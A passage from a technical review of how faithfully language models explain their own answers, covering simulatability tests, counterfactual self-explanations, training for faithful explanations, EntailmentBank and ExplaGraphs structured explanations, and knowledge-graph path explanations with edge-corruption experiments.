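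The test can show that an explanation helps predict a model's output, but not that it describes the computation inside the model. It covers yes-or-no questions and small changes to the original case, and for Qwen3-32B the gain fell as the changes grew larger. The models had no clear incentive to conceal their reasons, so the results may not carry over to a model that has one. A good average result also offers little reassurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

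### Objections to testing self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. They write that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and a model may generate what its user wants to hear.

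Their criticism of the tests themselves starts from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a language model's answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same prompt. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The third, which deletion tests rely on, is that each part of the input contributes independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that artificially altered inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit.

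These objections apply most directly to tests that delete or insert words. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* answers some of the same objections with data:

- *Random variation.* The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best NSG that any predictor could reach, given the models' inconsistency. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice what their explanations achieved. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.
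- *Sensitivity to the prompt.* Three versions of the instructions, tested on Qwen3-32B, gave an NSG between 26.3% and 29.9%, with overlapping margins of error.
- *Artificial inputs.* Most of the altered cases are real records.

None of this settles whether a model has access to its own reasoning, and there the evidence is thin on both sides.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. This use is sensible because a doctor can check an argument about a patient without knowing how the model produced it. But it mostly avoids the question of faithfulness, which matters again when the model makes the decision itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

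Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, raise a different problem, which concerns using language models as predictors. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of these outputs were errors, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and the category names, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. They seemed to be solving the task themselves, and adding explanations improved their predictions little.

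Replacing the category names with neutral labels such as "Class_1" created another problem, because the best-scoring explanation then simply revealed which category each label stood for. NSG partly avoids the first problem by subtracting the predictor's unaided performance. But an explanation that helps the predictor solve the task still raises the score, even if it reveals nothing about the model.

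### Having the model change its own answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would change it. In *e-SNLI*'s example of the race dog on a track, replacing "his yard" with "a track" would turn the contradiction into an entailment. The edited sentence is a counterfactual self-explanation. It is easy to test because researchers can give it back to the model and see whether the answer changes.

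Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to change the label, and then labelled the new version without being told its origin. The measure of faithfulness was the flip rate:

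flip rate = number of edits that changed the model's label / number of texts

The researchers also calculated the share of edits that fell on words which human annotators had marked as evidence.

Larger models did better on both measures. Size correlated with the flip rate at 0.87 and with the human-evidence measure at 0.78, and the flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in size. The trend is much clearer than for NSG, but the flip rate also depends on skill at the task. Anyone who can write a convincingly positive film review can flip the label of a negative one without knowing how the model classifies reviews. The result shows that larger models make more effective edits, but it is weaker evidence that they describe their own decisions better.

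In one version of the instructions, the model first had to identify the key reasons for its label and then edit those parts of the text. Its edits became smaller and closer to the human evidence, but they changed the label less often. The extra step thus made the explanations look better to people while making them less faithful by this test.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

Developers who can measure faithfulness can try to train for it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit, and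 a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy.

During training, an explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not. Otherwise it received 0. The overall score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always mentions the word, or never does, scores 0. If the word changes the answer in half the cases, a model that mentions it in 77% of those cases and 23% of the others scores about 0.54.

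The training raised Phi-CCT for inserted words from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. A simpler kind of training taught the models to say yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. Their replies correlated with the truth at 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But these models still failed to mention the word in their explanations, so detecting an influence and disclosing it evidently require different training.

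The researchers also used hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For these hints, the paper reports the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training. This may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on. Training on inserted words carried over only weakly to hints, with a score of 0.178 for Llama and no similar effect for Qwen.

Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the models' answers, and they did not update these records as the models changed. A model could therefore score better partly because its answers drifted towards the old records. The explanations also became shorter, which avoids false mentions but may leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers did not measure whether people found the new explanations convincing, or whether the models became worse at the tasks.

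A model can also be made consistent with its explanations by changing its behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a Llama model to describe how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It said that it would refuse those that invoke stereotypes, but then agreed to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. The researchers trained it either to state rules that fit its behaviour or to follow the rules it stated. After the first kind of training, another model's predictions of when it would refuse new requests rose from 36% to 92% correct. After the second, the Llama model's failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. These are general rules about refusing, which are probably easier to state than the reasons for a single answer.

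Training on more varied behaviour has had less success. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from their investigations. The larger model became better at reporting whether a hint had changed its answer (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. On behaviour that arose without planted hints, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

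### Whether the form of the explanation matters

None of these experiments compares a free-text explanation with a tree or a set of triples, but several vary the form in smaller ways. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. For some explanations, the researchers measured which parts of the passage had most affected the answer and inserted them into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each form raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

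| Form of explanation | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word, in a fixed sentence | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Both together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Free-text explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

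A stiff template that quoted the passage helped far more than a fluent rewording of the same kind of evidence. However, much of the benefit probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always have the advantage either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users led to better predictions than their reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have struggled to find what mattered in the reasoning.

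Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, varied who wrote the explanations rather than their form. They gave four models six solved examples with explanations and measured the models' accuracy on new questions from six sets of tasks. Another model's explanations usually helped most. On a sarcasm-recognition task, average accuracy was 58.7% with no explanations, 55.6% with the models' own and 81.4% with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. Human explanations raised accuracy on e-SNLI only from 72.4% to 72.6%. The researchers had each model explain the correct answer even when it had first given a wrong one, so the models' own explanations were not strictly accounts of their decisions.

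Dhaini and colleagues also selected the models' own explanations by faithfulness, using two automatic measures. Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point on average under either measure, while choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points under one and 4.1 under the other. The 4.1-point loss comes entirely from a set of mathematics problems. On the other five tasks, the explanations which that measure rated least faithful raised accuracy by nearly 3 points. The two measures also disagreed about roughly half the explanations, so the choice of measure clearly affects which explanations count as faithful. Some disagreement was inevitable because one measure counts only the top quarter as faithful.

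Karvonen and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of structure itself. They trained models to explain their behaviour either in a short paragraph or in a report with fixed headings. The report listed each cause with the experiment supporting it and each rejected idea with the evidence against it. They expected the report to help the models work through the causes before giving a final answer, but found no consistent benefit.

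A strict form can still make scoring exact. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and then to state each coin's probability of heads. If the model produces *h* heads in *n* flips and states a probability *p*, a program can score the statement directly:

score = *h* log *p* + (*n* − *h*) log(1 − *p*)

For 7 heads in 10 flips, stating a 0.7 chance of heads scores −6.1 and stating 0.5 scores −6.9, so the more accurate statement scores higher. Training on this score raised the agreement between stated and actual behaviour from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement) on coins left out of that training. The rules about refusing requests were written in ordinary sentences, and the researchers needed a jury of language models to judge whether each response followed them.

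## EntailmentBank and ExplaGraphs: explanations built as trees and graphs

The answer to a school science question usually rests on several facts, and a good explanation shows how they fit together. WorldTree only links facts that share words, so a reader can't see which facts combine first or what follows from them. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset that adds these steps by arranging facts, mainly from WorldTree, into entailment trees. The leaves are known facts. Each step combines statements into a conclusion that a person would typically draw from them, and the root restates the question and its answer as one sentence.

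### How an annotator writes a tree

Dalvi and colleagues trained three annotators, a mix of graduate and undergraduate students. For each question, the work had four stages:

1. A program searched WorldTree for facts that might be relevant and showed them in a drag-and-drop tool.
2. The annotator picked out the facts that the tree would probably need and sorted them into a few categories.
3. Starting from the leaves, the annotator joined facts and wrote the conclusion that followed from each group, adding missing facts by hand, until one conclusion answered the question.
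4. A different annotator reviewed every step.

Each step had to be a single inference, and the tree had to contain all the knowledge a young child would need. Annotators therefore had to write down facts so obvious that most people would leave them out.

The tree below has this form. A model trained on EntailmentBank wrote it to explain why cheese won't melt in a fridge (the wording here is shortened):

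- Fact 1: things put in a cold place stay cold.
- Fact 2: a refrigerator cools things.
- Conclusion A, from facts 1 and 2: things put in a refrigerator stay cold.
- Fact 3: the cheese is in the refrigerator.
- Conclusion B, from conclusion A and fact 3: the cheese stays cold.
- Fact 4: cold objects do not melt in the cold.
- Answer, from conclusion B and fact 4: the cheese will not melt.

Someone might object that the cheese could have been warm when it went in. The tree shows that this objection applies to fact 1 and that every later conclusion depends on that fact.

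A language model produces a string of text, so Dalvi and colleagues write each tree as a single line. In their notation, "&" means "and" and "->" means "entails":

`sent1 & sent2 -> int1: things put in a refrigerator stay cold; int1 & sent3 -> int2: the cheese stays cold; int2 & sent4 -> hypot`

Labels beginning with "sent" refer to facts in the model's input. Those beginning with "int" refer to intermediate conclusions, which the model has to generate, and "hypot" refers to the answer.

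Each EntailmentBank tree took about 20 minutes on average, including review. The whole dataset of 1,840 trees and 5,881 steps took about 600 paid hours. At that rate, explaining all 569,000 items in e-SNLI would take about 190,000 hours, or roughly 95 people working full-time for a year. This illustrative estimate is probably too high, because many e-SNLI pairs need only one inference. Half the trees in EntailmentBank have one or two steps, but the longest have 17.

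### Scoring a tree against one reference

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks. In Task 1, the model receives only the facts that belong in the tree. In Task 2, it receives 30 facts, most of them irrelevant. In Task 3, it has to find the facts in the whole collection.

To score a tree, a program first pairs each intermediate conclusion with the reference conclusion that rests on the most similar set of leaves. It then compares three things:

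- *Leaves:* whether the tree uses the right facts.
- *Steps:* whether each step combines exactly the same statements as a step in the reference.
- *Intermediate conclusions:* whether the wording is close enough in meaning to the reference, according to BLEURT, the learned metric that also appears in *e-ViL*.

Each part receives an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's elements that are right) with recall *R* (the share of the reference's elements that the model found):

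F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The overall score is stricter. A tree counts as perfect only if all three parts match completely, and otherwise it gets zero.

Suppose a model skips a step in the cheese example, concluding directly from facts 1, 2 and 3 that the cheese stays cold, and then adding fact 4. The reasoning is still valid, and the leaves score 1. But only one of the model's two steps matches one of the reference's three, so the steps score 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4, and the overall score is zero.

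This happens because the method treats the reference as the only valid tree, apart from changes in the order of its parts. Without that assumption, a program would have nothing to compare the model's tree with. Dalvi and colleagues made the assumption more reasonable by limiting the available facts, and in Task 3 they removed sentences that closely resembled those in the reference. But the same facts can still combine in different ways. When they checked 50 trees from Task 1 by hand, they judged 58% to be fully correct, while the automatic score was about 36%. BLEU likewise penalizes valid sentences that are worded differently from the reference. The tree scores do show whether the model's tree differs from the reference in its facts or in how it combines them.

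The 2021 baseline was the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5. In *SEER*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) later trained a smaller version of T5 by reinforcement learning. Each step scored 1 point if it matched the reference, −0.5 if the final tree didn't use it, and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on Task 3.

| System | Task 1: perfect trees (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) |
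|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 2021 baseline | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| SEER, 2024 | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | not tested | not tested | 11.0 |

Accuracy fell sharply as trees got longer. On Task 2, the 2021 model built 79.3% of one-step trees perfectly, 17.9% of two-step trees and none of those with six or more steps. On Task 3, the search program found only 66.1% of the necessary facts on average, so the model often could not build the reference tree.

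The version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It may also be weak evidence about GPT-4's own reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 gave the right answer 94% of the time, but its reasoning graph matched the reference only 10% of the time. Much of this gap probably comes from valid graphs that differ from the reference. Chen, Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to hallucination, meaning that the model invents false statements, but a model that invented most of its reasoning would be unlikely to get 94% of the answers right.

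### The rules of an ExplaGraphs graph

Entailment trees are made of whole sentences. In ExplaGraphs, where the task is to decide whether an argument supports or counters a belief, the explanation is a graph of short phrases. Besides limiting the length of phrases and the choice of relations, Saha and colleagues set these rules:

- The graph has three to eight edges.
- It includes at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument, in their original wording.
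- All its parts are connected, and no path along the edges leads back to where it started.

*Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2023) gives an example of an explanation graph. The belief is that social media lets people around the world connect, and the argument is that there was no quick and easy way to do so before. The graph uses four triples to explain why the argument supports the belief. Three of them are that social media causes connection, that connection is used for people, and that people are found all over the world. The fourth is (connection, made of, fast connection).

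The graph satisfies all the rules, but the last triple makes little sense by itself. A reader has to guess that it stands for the argument's point about speed. Saha and colleagues therefore also require a graph to be semantically correct. Each triple must make sense, and the graph must connect the argument to the belief without merely restating the belief. It must also show clearly whether the argument supports or opposes the belief.

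COPA-SSE, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, also uses triples, but with looser rules. In one item, a man wakes up late, and the right answer is that he missed a dentist appointment. The explanation has four triples. The first is (the man, HasProperty, sleepy). In the next two, sleepiness leads to oversleeping, and oversleeping makes people miss events. The last is (a dentist appointment, HasProperty, an event).

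Most readers will follow this explanation easily, but a program applying the ExplaGraphs rules would reject it as three separate pieces, because "sleepy" and "sleepiness" are different nodes and no edge links the appointment to the rest. Looser rules let people write more naturally but leave less for a program to check.

### What one graph cost

Saha and colleagues tested and trained crowd workers before hiring them for ExplaGraphs. The web page checked that each graph followed the structural rules before a worker could submit it. Three other workers then saw the belief and the graph, but not the argument, and had to infer whether the graph supported or countered the belief. If the majority got this wrong or called the graph incorrect, another worker revised it. The share of semantically correct graphs was 67% at first, 81% after one revision and 90% after two.

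Workers received 45 cents for creating or revising a graph and 10 cents for checking one. With three checkers, each round cost 75 cents per graph. All the graphs went through the first round, 33% went through a second and 19% through a third, which gives an estimated cost of

$0.75 × (1 + 0.33 + 0.19) = $1.14 per graph

before bonuses, fees and training. That is nearly four times the 30 cents that COPA-SSE's makers first paid for an explanation, although their figure leaves out the cost of rating it. Checking and repair account for about 60% of the $1.14.

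Saha and colleagues set their rates to pay $12 to $15 an hour, so 45 cents corresponds to about two minutes' work. An entailment tree took ten times as long, probably largely because annotators had to spell out more. A graph in ExplaGraphs has an average of 4.3 short triples, whereas an entailment tree has an average of 7.6 full sentences, and the annotator has to justify every step.

### Structural and semantic correctness

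ExplaGraphs scores a model's graph only if the model has correctly judged whether the argument supports the belief. A program first checks structural correctness by applying the rules. Graphs that pass then need a judge to assess their semantic correctness. Human judges are expensive, so Saha and colleagues trained a language model to read the belief and the graph and choose between "support", "counter" and "incorrect". It agreed with human judges only 68% of the time, so the semantic scores are much less certain than the structural ones.

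Early models often failed the structural test. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022), in *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, trained T5 on all 2,368 training examples. A program could parse 91% of its outputs as graphs, so the model had learned the notation. But 20% of the graphs were disconnected, 6% contained cycles and 14% had too few concepts from the belief or the argument. These are properties of the whole graph, so a model that writes one triple at a time can fail on them even when each triple is sensible. For example, the triples may form two unconnected pieces.

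One solution is to enforce the rules outside the model. In 2021, Saha and colleagues had a model estimate how likely each edge was, then used a separate program to choose the most likely set of edges that formed a connected graph without cycles. This greatly improved the graphs' structure, but human judges accepted only 12.5% of them as semantically correct.

Saha, Yadav and Bansal instead trained T5 to tell correct graphs from incorrect ones. They made some of the incorrect graphs by deleting edges, adding cycles or swapping relations, and took others from drafts that people had rejected when ExplaGraphs was built. Training with both kinds raised semantic correctness on the validation set from 31.6% to 38.4%. Adding the rejected drafts brought the largest single gain, from 35.1% to 38.4%, so the repeated rounds of checking had also produced useful training material.

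Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train FLAN-T5, a later model with 11 billion parameters. They rewarded graphs that resembled the reference and that a second model scored highly. The table gives results for the validation set.

| System | Structurally correct (%) | Semantically correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced by a separate program, 2021 | 62.3 | 18.5 |
| T5, 2022 | 46.5 | 31.6 |
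| T5, also trained on incorrect graphs, 2022 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
| FLAN-T5, 2023 | 47.0 | 35.2 |
| FLAN-T5 with reinforcement learning, 2023 | 61.8 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4, six examples and a list of relations, 2023 | 27.9 | 13.8 |

On the test set, human-written graphs scored 91.0% and 83.5%. They lost points on structure only because a model first had to judge the argument correctly.

GPT-4 correctly predicted whether an argument supported or opposed a belief in about 95% of cases, but few of its graphs were structurally correct. When the prompt had two examples and no list of permitted relations, only 6.5% were. Adding the list raised this to 19.6%, so some of the failures were due to the missing list.

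A model can also write several graphs and keep the parts that recur. Nair and Wang (2024), in *MIDGARD*, had GPT-3.5 write ten graphs per question. In simplified form, their program chooses the set of edges that maximises

Σ (*p*(*e*) − *t*)

without creating a cycle, where *p*(*e*) is the share of the ten graphs that contain edge *e*, and *t* is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, an edge found in four graphs adds 0.1 to the total, and one found in two graphs subtracts 0.1. Merging raised structural correctness from 23.7% to 30.3% and semantic correctness from 7.6% to 17.7%. Without the ban on cycles, the merged graphs did worse than a single one. The method also requires about ten times as much text from the model.

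### When structure saves time

EntailmentBank and ExplaGraphs need a new structure for every item, but the costs differ when many items can share one. In *Cross-Policy Compliance Detection via Question Answering*, Saeidi, Yazdani and Vlachos (2021) studied how people decide whether a situation complies with a government policy, such as the rules for a benefit. The possible answers are yes, no and not enough information.

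The researchers broke each policy into simple questions and joined them with AND, OR and NOT. If a policy requires two conditions and a person fails one, the answer is no, even if the description doesn't mention the other. If the person meets one and the description doesn't mention the other, the answer is "not enough information", and the structure shows which fact to ask for.

Two volunteers judged 50 situations, each under a different policy, both by giving one overall label and by answering a set of questions. Giving the label took 39 seconds on average, and answering all the questions took 27. The volunteers said that without the questions they had to break the policy down in their heads. Their agreement on the overall label, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.38 when they gave the label directly and 0.70 when a program worked it out from their answers.

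These times exclude writing the questions and the logic that joins them, which took an average of 113 seconds per policy. For *n* situations under one policy, the structured method takes 113 + 27*n* seconds and direct labelling takes 39*n*. The structured method is therefore faster overall for ten or more situations (*n* > 113/12 ≈ 9.4).

| Situations under one policy | Structured method (seconds) | Direct labels (seconds) |
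|---|---|---|
| 2 (fewest in the dataset) | 167 | 78 |
| 8 (the average) | 329 | 312 |
| 10 | 383 | 390 |
| 55 (most in the dataset) | 1,598 | 2,145 |

Across the whole dataset of 193 policies and 1,536 situations, the structured method would take about 17.6 hours and direct labelling about 16.6, but the structured method also provides a reason for each label and higher agreement. The estimate leaves out the time for reviewing the questions. It may also overstate the savings for policies with many situations, because someone who applies the same policy 55 times will get faster without any help.

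The rise in agreement may not mean that the labels are more accurate. Whoever writes the questions has already decided how to interpret the policy, so annotators no longer disagree about that, and if the interpretation is wrong, they will agree on a wrong label. A third researcher who reviewed 50 of the structures disagreed with four. The experiment was also small, and it compared structure with a bare label, not with a free-text explanation. Even so, it shows that annotators can build a structure by answering a fixed set of questions in less time than they take to choose a single label, provided enough cases share the questions.

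### Trees and graphs from newer language models

Language models have removed most of the time needed to write explanations, but getting the content right is harder. Chen, Tang and colleagues report that SEER runs in 3.9 seconds, compared with the 20 minutes a person needed to write an entailment tree.

In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to build trees that reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions of 70 scientific articles. The models had to label each step as deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (inferring a likely explanation for an observation). A program checked the result for cycles, disconnected parts and invalid labels, and sent faulty trees back to the model for correction. Three language models then voted on whether each step was valid. Their joint verdicts matched human judgements more than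 88% of the time.

Only 41.4% of the steps from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were valid. Claude Opus 4 covered more of the articles' main concepts than any other model (69.7%), but only 24.2% of its steps were valid. The task is harder than school science because an introduction leaves many assumptions unstated and isn't written as a proof. A step also counts as invalid if its labels don't fit together, so not every invalid step is a logical error. All ten models are now out of date, but the results still show that a tree can pass an automatic check when most of its steps are invalid.

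Models do better when the reasoning is already written down. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5 copied passages from free-text explanations into a fixed graph format, and its graphs agreed strongly with human annotators' judgements. *Graphionale* (2026) uses a language model to turn the reasons for an answer into argument maps for users.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared a conventional program with a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, at finding structural faults in argument graphs. They took graphs that people had annotated for 112 short texts and introduced 404 faults, including missing fields, references to nonexistent nodes and cycles.

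| | Program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in all three runs | 100% | 93% to 100%, depending on the type |
| Correct graphs wrongly rejected | 0 of 112 | 11 of 112 |
| Correct graphs whose verdict changed between identical runs | none | 6.2% |
| Typical time per graph | about 1 millisecond | about 2.8 seconds |

The language model was good at finding faults but also rejected about one in ten correct graphs, often because it mistook an exception to an argument for support. If it were the only check, an automatic system would keep sending correct graphs back for repair. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and other research has found that models get worse at this kind of check as graphs grow.

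Bąba and Chudziak also had Gemini add labels to the annotated graphs. For three kinds of label, the instructions listed the permitted values, and the model followed these instructions throughout 576 statements and 385 arguments. For a fourth, the type of argument, they only told it informally to use a standard classification, and it used labels from outside that classification in 24 of the 112 graphs. GPT-4's results on ExplaGraphs had also improved when the prompt listed the permitted relations.

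Bąba and Chudziak propose running the cheapest reliable check first. A program would test the structure of every graph, and a logic solver would then test whether the main claim survives the objections in the graph. A language model would judge only what remains, such as whether the graph matches the text, and people would decide the cases that are still unclear. So far they have measured only the structural part, which a program already checks exactly and at almost no cost.

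## Knowledge graphs beside the text and in place of it

In EntailmentBank and ExplaGraphs, the model produces the structure, but a model can also take one as part of its input. Since about 2019, researchers have given question-answering systems a piece of a knowledge graph alongside the text, and have presented the part the system weighted most heavily as the explanation for its answer. These explanations cost almost nothing, because knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet already exist and nobody has to write anything for a new question. A newer design removes the text, so the model must decide from triples alone.

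### How a path through ConceptNet becomes an explanation

*KagNet* (2019) was an early system of this kind. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, describe the design that most of these systems share. Given a multiple-choice question, the system scores each answer option in five steps:

1. A language model reads the question with the option and turns them into a list of numbers, *t*.
2. A program finds the ConceptNet concepts that the question and the option mention, and collects short paths that connect them, usually of two edges.
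3. A second network turns each path into a list of numbers, *p*ᵢ, and gives it an attention weight, *a*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1.
4. The network combines the paths into a summary of the graph, *g* = Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.
5. A small network reads *t* and *g* together and gives the option a score.

The option with the highest score becomes the answer, and the path with the largest weight serves as the explanation.

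In one example, the question is "What would you put in a teakettle?" and the right answer is water. One of the paths connecting the two concepts is that a teakettle is a kind of *x* and water is located at *x*. A reader will probably fill in "kettle" for *x*, but Chan and colleagues explain that path-based systems replace the middle concept with a placeholder to learn more general patterns. An explanation that restores "kettle" therefore includes something the model never used.

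### Corrupting every edge

If a model uses these paths as a person would, it should become less accurate when the graph is turned into nonsense. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this on two systems, RN and MHGRN, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each system with the real ConceptNet, froze the system so that it could not adapt, corrupted every edge in the graph and measured accuracy again.

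Their four simple methods were to swap relations between edges at random, replace each relation with the least plausible one, reattach edges to unconnected concepts, and delete all but ten edges. For the fifth, they used reinforcement learning to train a program that replaced relations with implausible ones while keeping the frozen system as accurate as possible.

To measure how far a corrupted graph had drifted from the original, the researchers used a separate model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a triple is to belong in ConceptNet. The similarity score is the average over all triples in the corrupted graph:

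similarity = (sum of the estimates for all triples) / (number of triples)

The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Graph given to the frozen system | Similarity (CommonsenseQA) | CommonsenseQA: RN / MHGRN (%) | OpenBookQA: RN / MHGRN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate text-only model) | – | 53.4 / 53.4 | 62.0 / 62.0 |
| Real ConceptNet | 0.94 | 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.8 / 68.0 |
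| Relations swapped | 0.83 | 53.4 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 67.3 |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 0.33 | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Edges reattached | 0.51 | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.6 / 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 0.93 | 52.2 / 51.0 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Learned replacement of relations | 0.31–0.32 | 55.2 / 55.5 | 67.3 / 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, no corruption lowered accuracy by more than 1 point, not even deleting nearly the whole graph. When the researchers replaced the summary *g* with zeros, which removes all information about the graph, accuracy was 64.8% for RN and 66.4% for MHGRN, so more than half of the improvement over the text-only model did not depend on the content of any path. However, OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, and RN's whole gain of 4.8 points amounts to 24 of them.

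On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple methods removed the entire gain, while the learned corruption preserved a little over half of it. Raman and colleagues conclude that the systems do not use the graph in a human-like way. The CommonsenseQA results support the narrower claim that the relations affect the predictions, but that a graph that makes little sense to people can still provide about half of the benefit.

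The researchers also asked three people to rate paths, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. For one question, about someone who chose not to print cards, the top path was (print, Antonym, handwritten) in the real graph and (print, NotDesires, handwritten) in the corrupted graph.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA: makes sense | CommonsenseQA: relevant | OpenBookQA: makes sense | OpenBookQA: relevant |
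|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ConceptNet | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned corruption | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Raters found even the real paths hard to understand and mostly irrelevant. They agreed with each other only slightly (0.19, where 0 is chance). They also saw the top path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, which may have lowered the relevance scores.

### Why a readable path can be unfaithful

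An attention weight shows how much a path contributed to the summary *g*, but not how much *g* contributed to the answer, which the text alone may have determined. In one of Chan and colleagues' comparisons on CommonsenseQA, a system with a graph answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, and a text-only model also got 46.0% of the same set right. About four in five of the first system's correct answers could therefore have come from the text alone, yet the system has a top-weighted path to display for each of them.

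The graph may also help in a way that depends little on any single path. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed as many internal connections from three such systems as they could without losing accuracy. In all three, the parts that represent individual concepts were dispensable, while the part that represents types of relation was hard to remove.

They then built a much simpler system. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the relation and on the roles of the two concepts, such as whether they come from the question or the answer. It then adds the sum of these numbers across the graph to a score from the text. If the concepts have the same roles, "a teakettle is a kind of kettle" and "a poodle is a kind of dog" get the same number.

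This counter has about 3,000 adjustable values, compared with 2.8 million in the graph component of *QA-GNN* (2021), one of the systems it replaced. On CommonsenseQA, the text-only model scored 68.7%, *QA-GNN* 73.4% and the counter 74.5%. Even a simple count of each edge type, fed into a small network, reached 74.1%.

A counter can do well because a correct answer tends to have more connections of certain kinds to the question. If the larger systems work in a similar way, showing one sensible path misrepresents the decision, which came from a total over many edges. Counting would also help explain how the learned corruption preserved accuracy, because a wrong relation doesn't lower accuracy if the system gives it the same value as the right one. The counter's success shows that counting is enough to reach this accuracy, but the larger systems may still work differently.

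The counter is also easier to explain faithfully, because Wang and colleagues can print the number for every edge and trace how the graph's contribution was calculated. That explanation is a sum, which is less appealing than a chain of facts, and it doesn't cover the score that comes from the text.

### What a defender of the paths can reply

The CommonsenseQA results are a partial defence, and Chan and colleagues found much the same when they shuffled ConceptNet's relations. Shuffling removed the gain from the graph completely in four of the six combinations of text model and graph model they tested, and mostly in the other two. The learned corruption also had an unusual advantage because the program could search for wrong relations that the frozen system happened to treat like the right ones. Raman and colleagues add that ConceptNet contains errors, and that some replacements may have corrected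 them.

Some tasks also require more than counting. *QA-GNN* reports an experiment with logical queries, such as finding the president of a European country that has not held the World Cup. The graph system did much better than a language model alone. This shows that such a system can combine facts in the graph when a task requires it, but not that it does so on everyday questions.

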